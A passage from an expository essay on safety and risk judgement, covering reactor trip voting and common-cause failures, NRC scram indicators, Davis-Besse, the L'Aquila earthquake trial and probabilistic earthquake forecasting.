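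Compared with requiring two channels out of four, requiring only one prevents about 4 more misses per million dangerous occasions but adds about 39,000 false trips per million safe ones. Even if dangerous occasions were as common as safe ones, this would be worthwhile only if a miss were about 10,000 times as bad as a false trip. If one occasion in a hundred were dangerous, a miss would have to be about a million times as bad.

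A fourth channel also lets technicians test or repair one channel while the reactor runs. If they take that channel out of the vote, the rule becomes two out of three, and a miss and a false trip each have a chance of about 0.03%. If they set it to count as tripped, any one of the other three can shut the reactor down, which lowers the chance of a miss to 1 in a million but raises the chance of a false trip to 3%.

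### When one fault affects every channel

These figures assume the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables or skews several channels at once. For example, a technician might calibrate all four with the same faulty voltmeter, or a flood might reach all the cables.

Suppose a shared fault disables all four channels on 1 in 10,000 of the occasions when they are needed. The chance of a miss under the two-out-of-four rule is now

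0.0001 + 0.000004 = 0.000104

This is 26 times the earlier figure, and the shared fault accounts for 96% of it. The usual ways of making the system more reliable hardly help:

| Arrangement | Misses per million dangers, independent faults only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Two out of four | 4 | 104 |
| One out of four | 0.01 | 100 |
| Two out of six | 0.0006 | 100 |
| Two out of four, each channel ten times more reliable | 0.004 | 100 |

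A rate of 1 in 10,000 is only a hundredth of each channel's chance of missing a danger. An engineer who overlooked the 1% of failures that channels share would underestimate the system's misses by a factor of 26. If channels shared 10% of their failures, four channels together would still miss dangers about a tenth as often as one.

Testing is a poor way to rule out such faults because they are rare. After 1,000 tests without a shared failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), which is 30 times the rate assumed here. Designers instead try to remove the connections between channels. They give each channel its own power supply and cable route, and they often monitor two different quantities, such as neutron levels and pressure, that can each reveal the same accident.

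Voting also can't protect against faults in the equipment that carries out the shutdown after the vote. In February 1983, the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey correctly sent a shutdown signal, but both breakers that should have cut power to the control rods failed to open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand. The next year, the NRC issued a rule to reduce the risk of control rods failing to drop on a shutdown signal. The agency had used risk calculations to decide that the problem deserved more attention, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body.

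### The earthquake that five stations reported

Shared faults can cause false alarms as well as misses. ShakeAlert, an early-warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), detects the first shaking from an earthquake that has already begun and warns people farther away before the strongest waves arrive. On 4 December 2025, it issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened.

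People received the alert through government emergency messages, the MyShake app and their phones' operating systems. Six days later, five members of Congress wrote to the agency that the alert had reached the San Francisco Bay Area and confused both emergency managers and the public (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025).

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation in which the system misinterpreted data from five seismometers near the California–Nevada border. Three produced false readings because of a single malfunction in the communications between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth was faulty. The fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to matter. Software safeguards against false alerts did not stop this one.

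Only three separate faults led the five stations to agree. If each kind of fault were present at one moment in a thousand, five independent faults would coincide at one moment in a million billion, while three would coincide at one in a billion, a million times as often. The true chance of a false alert is higher still, because many other combinations of stations could produce one. Drug regulators have the same problem when reports share a source, as the four Italian reports about obinutuzumab did.

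ShakeAlert could treat all stations on one communications link as a single vote, which would have cut the five to three. But it would respond more slowly to real earthquakes in areas that depend on one link, and people may get only a few seconds of warning. The USGS says it is changing how the software recognises false readings while still requiring extremely fast alerts.

### How the NRC counts scrams

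Reactor operators can scram a reactor by hand without waiting for the automatic system, as the operator at Salem did. The reactor's safety therefore also depends on whether they are willing to do so. The NRC counts these manual scrams and uses the total to help judge the plant.

The agency has graded reactors since April 2000 under a programme called the Reactor Oversight Process, which combines inspections with numerical indicators that plants report each quarter. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020) defines the main scram indicator as

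score = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 / hours critical in the same period

A reactor is critical when it sustains a chain reaction. 7,000 hours is about a year of operation at 80% of capacity. The count includes automatic and manual scrams. A reactor that was critical for 8,000 hours and had three scrams would score 2.6. A fourth scram would raise the score to 3.5, above the first threshold.

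| Score | Colour | Response | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 or less | Green | Normal inspections | |
| Above 3.0 | White | The NRC may increase its oversight | About 95% of plants had never scored higher |
| Above 6.0 | Yellow | The NRC takes specific actions | The yearly chance of core damage rises by 1 in 100,000 |
| Above 25.0 | Red | The NRC considers the loss of safety margin unacceptable | The yearly chance of core damage rises by 1 in 10,000 |

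The first threshold compares a reactor with its peers. The NRC took each plant's highest recorded score and chose a simple number that about 95% of the plants had not exceeded. The two higher thresholds come from computer models of accident risk at a range of plants. Analysts increased the scram rate in the models to see how much the calculated chance of core damage would rise.

The two higher thresholds imply that going from 6 to 25 scrams a year adds 9 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage, or roughly 1 in 200,000 per scram. This estimate is rough because plants differ and the NRC rounded the thresholds, but it suggests that a needless scram slightly raises the risk of core damage as well as costing money.

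Before adopting the indicators, the NRC tested the full set on 17 reactors whose performance its managers had already judged. The indicators could generally tell the poor performers from the superior ones but were less effective at identifying average ones. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures matched the managers' judgements most closely. Some reactors had poor ratings because of design problems or other issues that no valid indicator covered, and the NRC expected its inspectors to find those problems.

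### Would operators hesitate?

Industry representatives objected to counting manual scrams because they worried that an operator who saw trouble developing might delay shutting down the reactor to protect the plant's score.

The formula does create that incentive, because waiting never leads to a worse score than acting at once. If the operator waits and the trouble passes, the plant avoids a scram. If the trouble gets worse and the automatic system trips the reactor, the score is the same as if the operator had acted immediately.

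The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) describes the industry's proposed replacement, under which plants would count "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead of scrams. The count would include any unplanned response to abnormal conditions that took the reactor from critical to shut down within 15 minutes, whether operators inserted control rods, added neutron-absorbing boron or used some other method. The new name sounded less like a criticism of manual scrams, but they would still normally have counted.

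Volunteers at 21 reactors tried the replacement indicator for six months from October 2000. The NRC (2002) reported that both indicators counted the same eight scrams at these plants. But agency staff also reviewed all 92 scrams that US reactors had reported in 2000, before the trial, and found 13 that plants would probably not have reported under the new definition. A simple clarification would have restored six of them to the count. The joint working group of officials and industry representatives could not find one for the other seven.

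The NRC kept its original way of counting scrams because it concluded that the replacement would miss real scrams and still leave operators a reason to hesitate. Rejecting the replacement was reasonable, but it didn't resolve the industry's worry about hesitation. The trial compared two ways of counting scrams, and neither could detect an operator who hesitated if no scram followed. Testing for hesitation would have required comparing when operators acted with when their procedures required them to act, perhaps in a simulator.

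If manual scrams were left out of the count, an operator who expected an automatic trip could press the button first and keep the event off the plant's record. The count would also miss a large share of events. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a running tally of scrams reported to the NRC, lists 779 since 2011, of which operators initiated 315, or 40%. Operators do still use the button, but the tally can't show how often they waited too long.

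The trial was more useful for a second indicator, which counted scrams where a plant lost its normal means of removing heat. Based on past experience, the NRC expected about 2.4 such events at the trial plants in six months. Two events met a revised definition. The plants had reported neither under the existing guidance, although both should have counted. The NRC adopted the revised definition.

### Fewer scrams and an easier threshold

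Scrams have become much less common. NEI counted 285 unplanned reactor trips in the United States in 1988, 92 in 2000 and 48 in 2019. NukeWorker's tally averages 41 a year over the last five full years and reached 19 by 10 November 2026, a pace of about 22 for the year. These counts may not match exactly. According to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, the agency compiles its public scram data from event reports to study operating experience, and its total can differ from the number plants count for the indicator.

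Hesitant operators could have contributed to the decline, but they are unlikely to explain much of it, because the count fell from 285 to 100 between 1988 and 1999, before the Reactor Oversight Process began. Equipment also became more reliable. NEI, which has an interest in presenting its members as safe, put older and newer data on equipment failures and abnormal events into the NRC's own risk models for six types of plant. The newer data reduced the calculated chance of core damage by a factor of 4.3 on average. Better component reliability alone accounted for about a factor of two, and it does not depend on anyone's willingness to scram a reactor.

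The first threshold has stayed at 3.0. According to NEI, the NRC based it on the industry's performance in 1997 and 1998. If 41 scrams a year were spread at random across today's 95 reactors, a given reactor would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of four or more in a year. A reactor can now have several times as many scrams as its peers and still be Green. A lower threshold would restore the original comparison with industry performance, but it would also penalise small numbers of scrams that may be due to bad luck and give operators more reason to hesitate before shutting down a reactor.

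### The 2026 proposal to drop an indicator

The indicator for loss of heat removal kept causing disputes over definitions, and the NRC later replaced it with Unplanned Scrams with Complications, which counts scrams that require additional action from operators. In April 2026, the industry asked the NRC to abolish the replacement indicator.

In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026) argues on NEI's behalf that the main indicator already includes every complicated scram and that NRC inspectors follow up all unplanned scrams anyway. The separate indicator for complicated scrams has only one threshold, because the NRC could not link it directly to the chance of core damage. Its criteria also suit some designs badly, such as the AP1000, a newer reactor whose safety systems rely less on pumps. Riti adds that Congress and the president have told the NRC to cut duplicated oversight.

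He also calls the indicator a burden because it accounts for half of the questions plants have submitted about indicator rules since 2022. But that is four questions out of eight, or about one a year.

The argument about duplication is stronger for single events than for trends. Inspectors would still examine each complicated scram, but the main indicator counts a scram in which everything works the same as one in which cooling equipment fails. A separate count shows whether a plant is having more of the second kind. The NRC checked the separate count against past events. Where there was enough information to tell, the count included every scram that the agency had classed as a possible precursor to a serious accident or had sent a special team to investigate.

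The NRC has been noncommittal. At a meeting in November 2025, NRC staff said that reviewing such indicators would be one of their next tasks. Benney's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2026) records that by April the agency had replaced a planned review of all the indicators with case-by-case reviews. The agency also acknowledged receiving the proposal, along with another to drop an index of safety-system performance. The agenda for 23 July, in the NRC's *ROP Bi-Monthly* (2026), still listed the status of the proposals as an item.

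### Davis-Besse

A plant can also score well because its indicators do not measure the problem it has. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant had leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid, and its boric acid had eaten away the metal. The NRC estimated that no US reactor incident since Three Mile Island had come closer to a meltdown.

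The next month, the agency presented its assessment of the previous year at a public meeting near the plant. The assessment placed Davis-Besse among the country's top performers. *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, a review by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, which monitors nuclear safety, treats the case as the programme's worst failure.

The scram count could not have revealed the corrosion, because a slowly thinning lid does not trip a reactor. The NRC had an indicator for coolant leaks, with thresholds taken from the plant's licence limits, but the leak evidently stayed below them. The agency had never expected its indicators to catch everything, and meant inspections to fill the gaps. The current edition of its guidance, *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), still says that the indicators do not cover every aspect of a plant and that some serious events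 may come with little or no warning.

At Davis-Besse, however, the inspections depended on the plant's reputation. UCS quotes the NRC's task force, which found that the agency saw the plant as a good performer and gave priority to others in the region. Inspector posts stayed vacant for long periods while signs of the leak were appearing. In 1999, inspectors spent significantly fewer hours there than at comparable plants. This left fewer chances to find problems, which helped preserve the plant's good reputation. A mistaken belief about the plant had weakened the inspections just where the indicators could not detect problems, so the two checks were less independent than they looked.

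UCS also suspects that the NRC adjusts its findings to match the number of available inspectors. Part of its evidence is that each of the NRC's four regions had five or six reactors below the top category in an average quarter. This is weak evidence because the regions are roughly similar in size, so dividing the 23 reactors proportionally would give each region five to seven. The task force's account of Davis-Besse is much stronger evidence that staffing affected oversight.

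UCS also describes a success at Palo Verde in Arizona. When indicators and inspection findings began to show a decline there, the owner dismissed them as isolated events and statistical flukes. Each time the plant's rating worsened, more inspectors came and found more problems, until the owner replaced the senior managers and performance improved. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, good scores helped to prevent closer inspection.

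Top ratings are now so common that they reveal little about any one plant. In the 2000s, about 80 of roughly 103 reactors were in the top category in an average quarter. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports 90 out of 95. Much of the increase probably reflects real improvement, but a plant with a hidden fault like the one at Davis-Besse would most likely still get a top rating. The NRC can reduce the risk of missing such a fault by setting a minimum level of inspection for all plants, regardless of their scores.

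## What happened at L'Aquila

Misplaced confidence did far more harm in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, than at Davis-Besse. In March 2009, an official assured worried residents that a series of small earthquakes posed no danger. Six days later, a large earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some of them had stayed indoors after foreshocks, when they would previously have gone outside.

A court convicted seven scientists and officials of manslaughter over how they had assessed the earthquake risk and what they had led the public to believe. The judge accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, though many people still believe the seven were convicted for failing to predict it.

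### Tremors, radon and a call for calm

L'Aquila lies in one of the most earthquake-prone parts of Italy, and an earthquake in 1703 killed thousands of people there. A new series of tremors, most of them weak, began during 2008. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, counts about 50 in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March.

Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, measured radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock. He believed that a sudden increase meant an earthquake was coming, because rock under strain cracks and releases more gas. Geologists considered his method unsound, but his warnings spread and frightened people. L'Unità (2010) published a wiretapped call from 12 March in which Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, heard that Giuliani was forecasting a devastating earthquake for that night.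 Bertolaso replied that he would report Giuliani for causing alarm.

At the end of March, Giuliani warned of a strong earthquake near Sulmona, a town more than 50 km from L'Aquila, and people there panicked. Anyone who had acted on his warning would have evacuated the wrong town. The earthquake that later struck L'Aquila is also poor evidence for his method, since someone who warns repeatedly during a series of tremors has a good chance of giving a warning shortly before a large one.

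On 30 March, a magnitude 4.1 shock hit L'Aquila, the strongest so far. According to Crispi, the regional civil protection office announced the same day that it expected no further shocks, which nobody could have known. Bertolaso called a meeting of experts for the next day. Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, il verbale della commissione* quotes another wiretapped call, in which he described the meeting as a "media operation". He said the experts would explain that a hundred magnitude 4 shocks were better than silence, because they released energy and prevented a damaging shock.

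This theory was wrong. Each additional point of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take roughly 2,800 magnitude 4 shocks to release as much as one magnitude 6.3 earthquake. Koketsu and Oki estimate in *Sentenced scientists* that it would take about a million of the much weaker tremors typical of such a series to match a magnitude 6 earthquake.

### What the scientists said in the meeting

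The experts met in L'Aquila on the evening of 31 March, nominally as the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Civil Protection Department. The commission had 21 members and needed ten for a valid meeting, under rules reproduced in Procura di L'Aquila's *Memoria del P.M*, a memorandum by the local prosecutors. Only four members attended: the volcanologist Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, the geophysicists Enzo Boschi and Claudio Eva, and the engineer Gian Michele Calvi. Giulio Selvaggi, who ran the national earthquake centre, came with Boschi. The department sent its deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, and Mauro Dolce, the head of its seismic risk office. Local politicians also listened to the discussion.

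*New challenges for seismology and decision makers after L'Aquila trial* (Marzocchi, 2013) finds three main conclusions in the minutes: nobody can predict earthquakes with certainty, the L'Aquila region has the highest seismic hazard in Italy, and a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term. Boschi called a repeat of the 1703 earthquake improbable but said he could not rule it out. Another scientist said many such series of tremors had ended without a large earthquake, but nobody could promise this in a seismic zone. Selvaggi later recalled showing a map with L'Aquila in purple, the colour for the highest hazard.

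Barberi concluded that there was no reason to treat a series of small shocks as the precursor of a strong one. His critics often quote him as saying that the sequence "does not foretell anything". Cavallo (2015), in *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello*, points out that in the rest of the sentence Barberi drew attention to an area where a big earthquake would happen sooner or later. Cavallo firmly defends the scientists, but the omission does change the meaning.

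EPS News' *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015) summarises the meeting's conclusion in a stronger form, as a finding that the short-term risk was no larger than before. Thomas Jordan, who chaired the international commission set up after the disaster, told Physics World (*Scientists face trial over L'Aquila quake*, 2010) that the tremors had raised the probability of a large earthquake, though only to about 1% at most for that week. By his account, a large earthquake was still unlikely, but the claim that the risk had not risen was wrong. Marzocchi, a scientist at the national geophysics institute, told the same magazine that he and his colleagues had begun testing a model to calculate such probabilities but did not yet trust it enough to make a forecast.

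The minutes are imperfect evidence. Boschi dismissed them as irrelevant because they were written after the earthquake, when everyone had a reason to remember being cautious. But they contain remarks that nobody would have invented to look good, such as that the recorded shocks were unlikely to damage the structure of buildings.

According to Koketsu and Oki, Barberi told the meeting that he had heard the department's deputy head say in the media that the release of energy made a large shock less likely, and he asked what the others thought. Koketsu and Oki take this as a sign that he was worried about what officials were telling the public.

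### What the public heard

De Bernardinis had recorded a television interview a few hours before the meeting, but it aired afterwards. Viewers could easily mistake it for the experts' verdict, especially since he attributed his opinion to them. He said there was no danger and that the scientific community kept telling him the situation was favourable because of a continuous discharge of energy. He also described the tremors as normal for the area.

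Accounts conflict over who took part in the press conference after the meeting. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the prosecution claimed Barberi and De Bernardinis both took part and conveyed a reassuring message. EPS News reports that no scientists were present. In an interview reported by Blitz Quotidiano, Boschi said that he had already left and that nobody could find the recording. Koketsu and Oki found that nobody corrected the claim about energy and that local television announced a declaration of safety.

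In draft minutes quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, the regional civil protection councillor, Daniela Stati, thanked the experts for statements that would allow her to reassure the population through the media. The public heard that there was no danger, although the experts had described a large earthquake as unlikely but possible.

On the night of 5 April, two more shocks of about magnitude 4 struck, at 22:48 and 00:39. Many local families had a habit of going outside after a strong shock in case a worse one followed, and parents taught it to their children. Prosecutors later argued that De Bernardinis had persuaded people to abandon this habit. He had said that the shocks would not grow stronger, and these two seemed to prove him right because they were no stronger than the one on 30 March. At 3:32 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people and injured about 1,600.

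### The charge and the verdicts

Residents filed a complaint in August 2009, and a judge sent the seven men from the meeting to trial in May 2011. Prosecutors accused them of making an approximate, generic and ineffective assessment of the risk, and of giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. In their memorandum, the prosecutors named 32 people who had died, about a tenth of all the deaths, and one who was injured. They claimed that all of them had stayed indoors solely because of the defendants' conduct. By the time of the appeal, 29 deaths were at issue.

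| Date | Court | Six experts | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | Trial court | Six years in prison | Six years in prison |
| November 2014 | Appeal court | Acquitted | Two years, for 13 of the 29 deaths |
| November 2015 | Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court | Acquittals upheld | Conviction and sentence upheld |

De Bernardinis's final sentence was suspended. Bertolaso was tried separately for manslaughter, accused of sending the experts to L'Aquila to give false reassurance. The court acquitted him in 2016, as reported in GSSA's *Seven-year legal saga ends as Italian official is cleared of manslaughter*.

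The seven were convicted for playing down the risk, not for failing to predict the earthquake, and none of them went to prison, because the appeal court overturned or reduced every sentence before anyone served it. The confusion about the charge began before the trial, when more than 5,000 researchers signed a letter from the national geophysics institute. The letter called the allegations unfounded because no accepted method could predict earthquakes in the short term, which was true, but the prosecutors had not alleged a failed prediction. News agencies repeated the mistake for years. In *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*, Mackinnon (2014) writes that the seven had faced jail for failing to predict the earthquake, then gives the actual reason in the next paragraph.

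### Why the trial judge convicted all seven

Judge Marco Billi explained his verdict in more than 900 pages. Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* sets out the judge's reasoning. A 1992 law made the commission responsible for helping to predict and prevent disasters, and Billi took this to include assessing the risk from events that nobody can predict. He reasoned that the defendants could have assessed the risk more carefully because they knew the city's history and how vulnerable its buildings were. He also faulted them for sounding certain, since he argued that science cannot predict whether or not an earthquake will happen.

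Billi then had to show that this negligence had caused deaths, which was harder because the victims had chosen to stay indoors. The prosecution called an anthropologist, who argued that statements from scientific authorities shape how people understand a danger and therefore how they behave. Billi accepted this as a scientific law. To apply it to each victim, he asked relatives and friends how the person had reacted to earlier shocks, whether the person had known the outcome of the meeting, and whether the person's behaviour had changed afterwards.

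Some cases failed, including that of an elderly woman who could not spend long outdoors at night and so slept near her front door to get out quickly. Her roof collapsed too suddenly for her to escape, and Billi decided that better information would not have saved her.

The supposed scientific law was the weakest part of the judgment. Crispi explains that the anthropologist had based his account on the testimony of the victims' relatives and friends, and that the court used the same testimony to rule out other explanations. A theory built from a set of cases will fit those cases, so the fit did not test the theory. Billi added that he would have reached the same result from common experience, without any scientific law.

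He also never established what a proper assessment would have concluded. Crispi criticises him for not appointing independent experts to say what conclusions the seismology of the time could support. If a careful analysis had produced a figure of about 1%, it is hard to know whether residents would have gone outside on hearing it. They might well have kept to their old habit if nobody had said anything, so the case against the reassurance is much stronger than the case against the assessment.

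### Why the appeal court convicted only one

The three appeal judges treated the assessment and the public statements separately. They ruled that the meeting had not met the legal conditions for a session of the commission and was only an informal consultation of experts. The participants therefore had no collective duty, so the judges considered what each had said. They found the scientific opinions correct by the standards of the time and saw nothing reassuring in them.

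The judges also found that the experts' opinions could not have caused any deaths, because the public did not learn of them until after the earthquake. Barberi had given an interview, but according to Cavallo no witness mentioned it as a reason for staying indoors. Survivors and relatives remembered what De Bernardinis had said in an interview before the meeting. Cavallo thinks that if someone had cancelled the meeting after De Bernardinis's interview, probably not one more life would have been saved. This seems right about the scientists' opinions but less so about the meeting itself, because the gathering of Italy's leading experts in the city gave De Bernardinis's words extra weight when the interview was broadcast that evening.

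De Bernardinis's lawyers argued that the victims had made a free choice, which broke the chain of cause and effect. The appeal judges disagreed, although they rejected the anthropologist's theory as untested and ruled that no scientific law can explain such individual decisions. They accepted, as a matter of common experience, that people tend to rely on what public authorities tell them about a danger, particularly when science appears to support it. To convict him over a particular death, they also needed evidence that the victim had always gone outside after shocks, had heard his words and had stayed in because of them. They found it for 13 of the 29 victims and had a reasonable doubt about the other 16.

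This approach is more careful than Billi's, but it still depends on relatives' memories of why someone stayed at home, and bereavement may change those memories. Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* reports that defence lawyers made this objection at the first trial. The appeal judges found that much of the population had not felt reassured. This finding is consistent with the convictions, since a message can persuade 13 people without calming a city, but it means the judges could not infer the message's effect on any victim from its effect on the public.

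They treated De Bernardinis's fault as slight, partly because other people's unlawful acts had left buildings vulnerable. The geophysicist John McCloskey had argued in 2010 that prosecutors would do better to investigate why so many fairly new buildings had collapsed.

The Court of Cassation upheld both halves of the judgment. *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello* (Cavallo, 2016) quotes the court's view that a scientist's social responsibility begins "with the social communication of science". Experts are therefore free to explore ideas among themselves. Officials who inform the public about a danger have a stricter duty to be scientifically correct, clear and unambiguous.

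### When courts blamed the victims

Families also sought compensation, and in some of these cases, by contrast, the judges faulted the victims for staying indoors. In 2022, a civil court in L'Aquila considered a collapsed building in Via Campo di Fossa where 24 people had died. It assigned 30% of the blame to the victims because they had gone to bed after two noticeable shocks, according to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, per il giudice le vittime sono morte al 30%* (2022). Eight of the 32 people in the prosecutors' memorandum had died in the same street. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) reports that an appeal court refused compensation to the families of seven students in 2024 and called the students' decision to stay inside "incautious".

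These rulings do not strictly contradict De Bernardinis's conviction, since the evidence about each victim was different. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people reasonably rely on official advice, because a resident who believed the deputy head of civil protection would not have thought it incautious to go to bed.

### Competing readings of the case

Many scientists saw the prosecution as an attack on science. The day after the first verdict, the commission's president, Luciano Maiani, and two other members resigned, as did an official responsible for earthquake and volcano risk. *Italy disaster experts quit over quake trial* (2012) reports that they felt unable to do their jobs. Billi insisted that science was not on trial. Scotti accepts that Billi did not punish a failed prediction, but asks how anyone can predict a risk without being able to predict the earthquake and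 its magnitude.

Her objection isn't convincing, because estimating a risk only requires a probability. The hazard map that Selvaggi showed was such an estimate. The scientists had a better complaint, which was that Billi had convicted them partly for opinions they gave in a closed meeting. If that ruling had stood, experts would have had good reason to say as little as possible to the officials they advised.

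Another reading blames poor communication. Shore (2012), in *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain*, argues that the scientists were the only people who could have corrected the false reassurance, and did not. Cavallo replies that monitoring the news was the job of the department's press office. That is reasonable as a general rule, but if the minutes record Barberi's question accurately, he already knew about the claim and did not need to monitor the news. A short public correction would have been easy, though failing to make one is much less serious than manslaughter. In Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey approved of the acquittals but also said that scientists need to take responsibility for how others communicate their findings.

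Koketsu and Oki put more weight on the confusion between advisers and officials. They think the department had decided on its message before the meeting and exploited the scientists to give it authority. Billi thought the scientists had gone along with the "media operation" knowingly and uncritically. Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* objects that the prosecution could not claim both that the outcome was fixed in advance, which would mean the scientists were at least partly fooled, and that the department really wanted their opinion. A third possibility is that some of the scientists understood what the officials wanted and saw no harm in it, but the appeal court found nothing in their opinions to support a conviction on that basis.

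This reading explains the most. De Bernardinis announced a scientific conclusion before the scientists had met, and the politicians in the room then treated a guarded opinion as permission to reassure people. Nobody had the job of checking that the public message matched the advice. The confusion was worse because Dolce was both an engineering professor and an official of the department asking for advice.

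*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* adds that the experts assessed the danger in purely technical terms and did not involve local people. Residents already had a habit of spending the night outdoors as a precaution, with little hardship beyond the cold. To preserve that habit, the experts did not need to order an evacuation, and the officials needed to say only that a large earthquake was possible.

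Italy has since tried to separate these responsibilities more clearly. The Civil Protection Department reorganised the commission's structure and procedures, according to Scienza in rete's *Italian geologist reflects on tragedy of 2009 earthquake*. EPS News reports that fear of prosecution made some scientists so cautious that they contributed to false or exaggerated alarms.

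## Acting on small earthquake probabilities

The officials at L'Aquila could have told residents how likely a large earthquake was instead of telling them there was no danger. Seismologists can calculate such probabilities, and operational earthquake forecasting means routinely updating and officially publishing them. A forecast covers the days or weeks ahead, unlike ShakeAlert, which responds to an earthquake that has already begun. The probabilities are almost always small, so the hard part is finding precautions worth taking.

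After the disaster, Italy appointed an international commission to advise on earthquake forecasting. Its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), distinguishes a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place and period, from a forecast, which gives a probability. The commission reviewed radon, groundwater, animal behaviour and other supposed precursors, and found none that reliably signals a large earthquake. Researchers had tended to publish their successes and often had not recorded how a measurement behaved when no earthquake followed, so nobody could calculate its false alarm rate.

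### From a swarm to a probability

Forecasting models rely on the fact that earthquakes cluster: each one makes others nearby more likely for a while. They also rely on a steady relation between small and large earthquakes. If N is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M, then

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here a reflects how active the area is. b is usually close to 1, which means earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

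The most widely used clustering model is called ETAS, for epidemic-type aftershock sequence. In a common form, it gives the expected rate of earthquakes at time t as

rate(t) = μ + Σ K × 10^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

The background rate is μ, and the sum runs over every past earthquake, with magnitude Mᵢ and time tᵢ. M₀ is the smallest magnitude counted. Seismologists fit the other values to past records. In the formula, larger earthquakes trigger more shocks, and the effect fades roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, since p is close to 1. The formula treats foreshocks and aftershocks the same way, because people can only tell them apart once the sequence is over.

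To get the chance of a large earthquake, seismologists multiply this rate by the share of earthquakes that reach the size in question. Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, did such calculations for the area within 20 km of the L'Aquila earthquake. Between April 2005 and the end of 2008, instruments there recorded 297 shocks of at least magnitude 1.3, or about 0.22 a day. With b = 1, one in 100,000 of these should reach magnitude 6.3, which gives a daily probability of about 0.0002%, or one such earthquake every 1,200 years. (The paper prints 0.002%, but its other figures show that this is ten times too high.)

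If a swarm raises the rate to ten shocks a day, the daily probability rises to 0.01%. The ratio between the raised probability and the usual one is called the probability gain, and here it is about 45. Gulia and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the probability just before the earthquake:

| Method | Daily probability of magnitude 6.3 or more | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | 0.0002% | 1 |
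| ETAS, two versions | 0.005% and 0.01% | 20 to 45 |
| Recent rate of shocks, b fixed at 1 | 0.01% | 45 |
| Recent rate of shocks, b also updated | 0.45% | 2,000 |

The last estimate is so much higher because the small shocks before the earthquake included an unusually large share of stronger ones. The share of stronger shocks also rises in laboratory experiments as rock nears its breaking point. Before the earthquake, b fell from 1.0 to 0.66. Over the five magnitude units from 1.3 to 6.3, this drop multiplies the expected number of large earthquakes by 10^(0.34 × 5), or about 50. The estimate is therefore fragile, and an error of 0.05 in b would change it by a factor of about 1.8.

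### Why a thousandfold gain leaves a small chance

A probability gain multiplies the baseline probability. At L'Aquila, a gain of 1,000 would have raised the daily probability to about 0.2% and the weekly probability to about 1.6%. A daily probability of 5% would have required a gain of more than 20,000. In *The Value, Protocols, and Scientific Ethics of Earthquake Forecasting*, Jordan (2013) puts the largest gains at about 1,000 and says that the resulting probabilities rarely exceed a few percent, even over weeks.

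A rule of thumb gives a similar result. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2009), in *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions*, put the chance that a moderate earthquake is followed by one at least as large at 2% to 5%. The shock of 30 March 2009 had a magnitude of 4.1. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 is 2.2 units higher and about 160 times rarer, so the chance of one following was 0.01% to 0.03%. Jordan's ceiling of about 1% for that week was therefore high compared with ordinary clustering models, which give less than 0.1%.

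Probabilities this low can't support useful yes-or-no predictions. Jordan and colleagues point out that if the probability is always low, any alarm threshold will produce many false alarms or miss many earthquakes, however good the model is. Most large earthquakes also have no recognisable foreshocks, so a model based on swarms gives no useful warning of them.

### Would evacuating L'Aquila have paid?

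Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, tested evacuation with a cost-benefit analysis, a method Marzocchi and Woo (2009) had proposed for volcanic eruptions. The calculation uses the probability of an earthquake to estimate the probability of strong shaking, and from that the expected building collapses and deaths. It then compares the value of the lives an evacuation is expected to save with the cost of evacuating. Van Stiphout and colleagues concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective, and that future measures should concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

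Gulia and colleagues repeated the analysis with updated methods. They valued a life at $1 million and tried evacuation costs of $20, $50 and $500 per person per day. Under the cost-loss rule, a $50 evacuation is worth its cost if it lowers a person's chance of dying that day by at least 1 in 20,000. The threshold is 1 in 50,000 at $20 and 1 in 2,000 at $500.

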